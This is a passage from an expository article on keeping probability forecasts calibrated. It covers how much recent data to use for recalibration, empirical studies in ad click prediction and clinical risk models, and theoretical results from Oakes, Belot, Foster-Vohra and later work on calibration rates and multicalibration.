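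These figures measure discrimination. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports both discrimination and calibration for a separate model that rates a main model's answers. The rating model kept an AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893 and an ECE between 0.092 and 0.119 when applied to versions of the main model from other stages of training. It was less consistent on later versions trained with RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence. These results are encouraging for small updates, but they don't separate out the questions on which the main model's knowledge had changed.

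### How much recent data to use

Recalibration on new cases can correct any of these kinds of drift, but someone has to decide how far back to go. Recent cases are the most relevant, and there are few of them. Suppose *n* answers are graded per day, the true frequency *f* at some confidence level moves by δ per day, and a developer estimates it from the last *w* days. The expected squared error is roughly

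$$\frac{f(1-f)}{nw} + \left(\frac{w\delta}{2}\right)^2$$

The first term is chance variation, which shrinks as the window gets longer. The second is lag, since the average case in the window is *w*/2 days old. The sum is smallest at

$$w = \left(\frac{2f(1-f)}{n\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 100 graded answers per day, a frequency near 80% and a drift of 0.1 points per day, the best window for estimating the current frequency is about 15 days. Its typical error is 1.3 points. A one-day window would have an error of 4 points, nearly all from chance, and a 60-day window would have one of 3 points, nearly all from lag. If the drift were ten times as fast, the best window would be about three days. For long-horizon forecasts, even the newest settled cases are old, so no choice of window removes the lag.

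The formula assumes steady drift, but drift is often uneven. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied models that predict the probability that someone will click on an online ad. Advertisers multiply this probability by the value of a click to decide how much to bid. The data cover 40 million ads shown over ten days in October 2014. People clicked on 17% of them. Liu trained three models on five days and tested them on the next four, then repeated this with both periods shifted by one day.

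Contrary to Liu's expectation, calibration did not get steadily worse with time since training. With the first training window, a logistic regression's predictions were too low by 0.44, 0.80 and 0.31 points on the first three days and too high by 0.31 on the fourth. The two neural networks' predictions also went from too low to too high. With the second window, the models shared no common change of sign, and the logistic regression's error on the date that had been the fourth day was only 0.07 points. So neither the date nor the time since training determined the error. Ten days of data with two overlapping training windows are enough to show that a correction can be out of date by the next day, but not what happens over months.

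Liu then recalibrated each model on the hours just before each test period. With a six-hour window, this raised the ECE in about a third of cases. The worst case was the logistic regression on the fourth day, where the ECE rose from 0.0054 to 0.0112. The model's predictions had been 0.71 points too low the evening before, so the correction raised them, but on the fourth day the uncorrected predictions were already too high.

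| Window | Cases made worse, out of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 15 to 18 |
| 6 hours | 13 to 17 |
| 12 hours | 3 to 5 |
| 24 hours | 9 to 11 |

The ranges cover three training runs. A six-hour window contained over 600,000 ads, so too little data doesn't explain the failures. When Liu drew a sample the size of the one-hour window from the full 12 hours, the correction kept 88% of the 12-hour window's advantage over the one-hour window. People who see ads in the evening probably differ from those who see them at noon, so a window needs to cover the kinds of cases that will appear in the next period. It is less clear why 24 hours did worse than 12. In a simulated auction, recalibration changed profit by less than 0.3%.

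When graded cases are scarce, a simple correction is safer than a complicated one. Ma and colleagues tried both refitting their whole score and intercept recalibration, which adds one constant to the log-odds of every prediction. In 2017 the constant needed was about −0.27, which lowers a 10% risk to 7.8%. With 250 new records, containing about 19 to 27 suicide attempts, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. With 2,000 records, intercept recalibration brought the score close to calibration in at least 92% of repetitions. In 2021, when the score was already calibrated, updating it on small samples mostly added noise.

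Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, recommend models that combine old and new data and update smoothly. Others update only when they find evidence of drift. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical risk that were updated this way from 2014 to 2023. Monitoring triggered two recalibrations for the model that predicts deaths, four for the pneumonia model and six for the hospital readmission model. The readmission model needed two recalibrations in 2014 and two more in 2020, so an annual schedule would have provided too few in both years.

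### Why no fixed rule stays calibrated on every sequence

All these corrections assume that the near future will resemble some part of the past. Without that assumption, a forecaster would have to stay calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. In 1985 David Oakes proved that no deterministic forecaster, meaning one that derives each forecast from the record by a fixed rule, can do this.

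In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot (2013) presents the argument with nature as an opponent who looks at each day's forecast and makes it rain exactly when the stated probability is below 50%. For example, the forecaster might start at 50% and then always state the share of rainy days so far.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | 50% | 0% | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% |
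| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |

It rains on half the days and the average forecast approaches 50%, so the forecasts are calibrated overall. But it never rains after a forecast of 50%, and it always rains after a lower one. Any other fixed rule fails in the same way on a sequence where it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, because each forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. The rule fully determines this sequence in advance, so the actual weather could follow it by coincidence.

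This is compatible with Dawid's theorem that anyone with a consistent set of probabilities must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, because such a forecaster gives a total probability of zero to the outcome sequences on which the forecasts would be miscalibrated. Mark Schervish replied to Dawid that every forecaster has uncountably many such sequences. Dawid answered that they could still be negligible because together they have probability zero.

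Belot argues that calibrated sequences are negligible by another standard. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding any finite number of days to a weather record. The first player wants the forecaster to end up calibrated. On each turn, the second player follows Oakes's rule until the average error is at least 25 points, either on days with forecasts below 50% or on the others. After 1,000 days of perfect calibration, this takes at most about 1,000 more. The first player can reduce the error, but the second can always raise it again, so it never settles at zero. In topology, a property that the second player can always force in this way counts as typical. A typical sequence even prevents calibration for every forecaster that a computer program could carry out.

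Sequences that are typical in Belot's sense need not be probable. If a fair coin decides the weather, a forecaster who states 50% every day will be calibrated with probability one, even though the sequences on which this happens are rare in Belot's sense. The result therefore doesn't predict that real forecasters will fail. Belot argues against the view that rationality requires people to be certain of their own calibration, and he accepts that a practical statistician has little to worry about. That certainty comes from the forecaster's assumptions about the sequence, and drift is a common way for such assumptions to fail.

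### A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that randomness removes the obstacle. Their forecaster chooses each forecast partly by chance, and the weather cannot depend on the result of that choice. Such a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence without any knowledge of meteorology, using only its own past forecasts and their outcomes.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance of rain. Nature can no longer make all the 49% days wet and all the 51% days dry. It could make every day wet, but then the forecaster would see that both forecasts were too low and raise them.

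Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, outline a short proof by Sergiu Hart. The main steps are:

1. Allow only a limited set of forecasts, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and so on.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the probability with which nature was about to make it rain. Stating the nearest allowed number would then leave only rounding errors and luck, whatever nature's strategy.
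3. Apply the minimax theorem from game theory. In a finite game between two opponents, if one player could keep the expected loss below some level by learning the other's strategy first, that player also has a randomized strategy that does so without learning it.

The third step proves that the forecaster exists but gives no practical way to compute its forecasts. Other proofs give algorithms, and *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009) lists several of them.

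The same argument gives the rate of convergence. Let the allowed forecasts be a distance ε apart and let there be *T* days. Rounding adds a total error of about ε*T*. There are about 1/ε levels with ε*T* days each, and luck adds about the square root of the number of days at each level, so

$$\text{total error} \approx \varepsilon T + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon T} = \varepsilon T + \sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$$

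The two terms are equal when ε is *T* to the power −1/3, which makes the total error proportional to *T* to the power 2/3. Dividing by *T* gives the ECE, which shrinks as *T* to the power −1/3. Ignoring constants, the ECE would be 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million.

Nobody had improved on the exponent 2/3 for more than two decades until Dagan and colleagues recently lowered it by an unspecified amount. Their method uses the forecaster's freedom to round up or down, so a 42% chance of rain can be stated as 40% or 45%. If it has rained on more than 45% of the earlier days with a forecast of 45%, stating 45% again tends to bring the observed frequency closer to 45%. To find out how much error the worst sequence of outcomes can still cause, they study a game in which one player picks cells on a board and the other marks each with a plus or a minus. With each new mark, the second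 player can erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The fewer marks that player can leave on the board, the lower the forecaster's error.

Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy for this game and proved an exponent of about 0.66294, the first explicit value below 2/3. After a million forecasts, that would lower the ECE from 0.0100 to about 0.0095, again ignoring constants, so the advance matters more for theory than for practice. In another 2026 paper, Zhang gave a forecaster that also beats 2/3 and runs in reasonable time.

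A forecaster needs very little randomness to guarantee approximate calibration. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes a result by Kakade and Foster in which the forecaster follows a fixed rule and only rounds the answer at random. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, remove the randomness entirely. Their forecaster states two nearby probabilities, such as 49% and 50%, and the test uses whichever is closer to the outcome. With this allowance, a fixed rule can achieve approximate calibration, and the error shrinks faster than with randomization. Oakes's argument therefore depends on tiny differences between forecasts, which would rarely matter to someone using them.

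The guarantee holds only if outcomes don't react to the published forecast. As Belot notes, randomizing makes no difference if the weather can depend on the forecast already issued. Real outcomes sometimes do react to forecasts. Doctors treat the patients whom a model rates as high-risk, and customers may withdraw their money from a bank after reading that it is likely to fail.

### Tests that require more than a good record

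Foster and Vohra's result means that a good calibration record, however long, doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. A forecaster who states 50% every day in Dawid's alternating weather is also well calibrated. The Brier score would distinguish this forecaster, who would score 0.25, from one who noticed the pattern, who would score 0. Dawid's stricter tests would also distinguish them, because they check calibration on days selected using the available information.

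*Predictions as statements and decisions* proposes a test of this kind, which checks calibration for every combination of a forecast and a signal the forecaster could see. Checking calibration for each forecast and each signal separately is not enough. Suppose the signal is wind direction, east or west, and the four combinations in the table are equally common.

| | East wind | West wind | Both |
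| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast 40% | rain on 20% of days | rain on 60% | 40% |
| Forecast 60% | rain on 80% of days | rain on 40% | 60% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The forecasts are calibrated at each stated probability. They are also right on average for each wind direction, since the mean forecast and the frequency of rain are both 50%. But they are off by 20 points for every combination of stated probability and wind direction. The multicalibration loop corrects these combinations.

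A forecaster with no theory of the weather can learn to pass this test too, if the tester names the signals in advance. But the forecaster has to use whatever information the signals contain about rain. In the alternating weather, with yesterday's weather as the signal, the forecasts would have to move toward 0% after wet days and 100% after dry ones. Passing then shows that the forecasts contain the information in those signals, but not that they would keep working if the pattern changed.

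Calibration should also be tested by date, because a long-run average can hide recent errors. A model that always states 80%, and is right 90% of the time in its first year and 70% in its second, is perfectly calibrated over the two years but overconfident now. The long-run theorems allow much larger recent errors. A total error of 10,000 over a million forecasts is an ECE of 0.01, but all of it could come from the latest 20,000 forecasts, each off by 50 points. Testing each month separately would reveal this quickly if enough of the month's outcomes were known.
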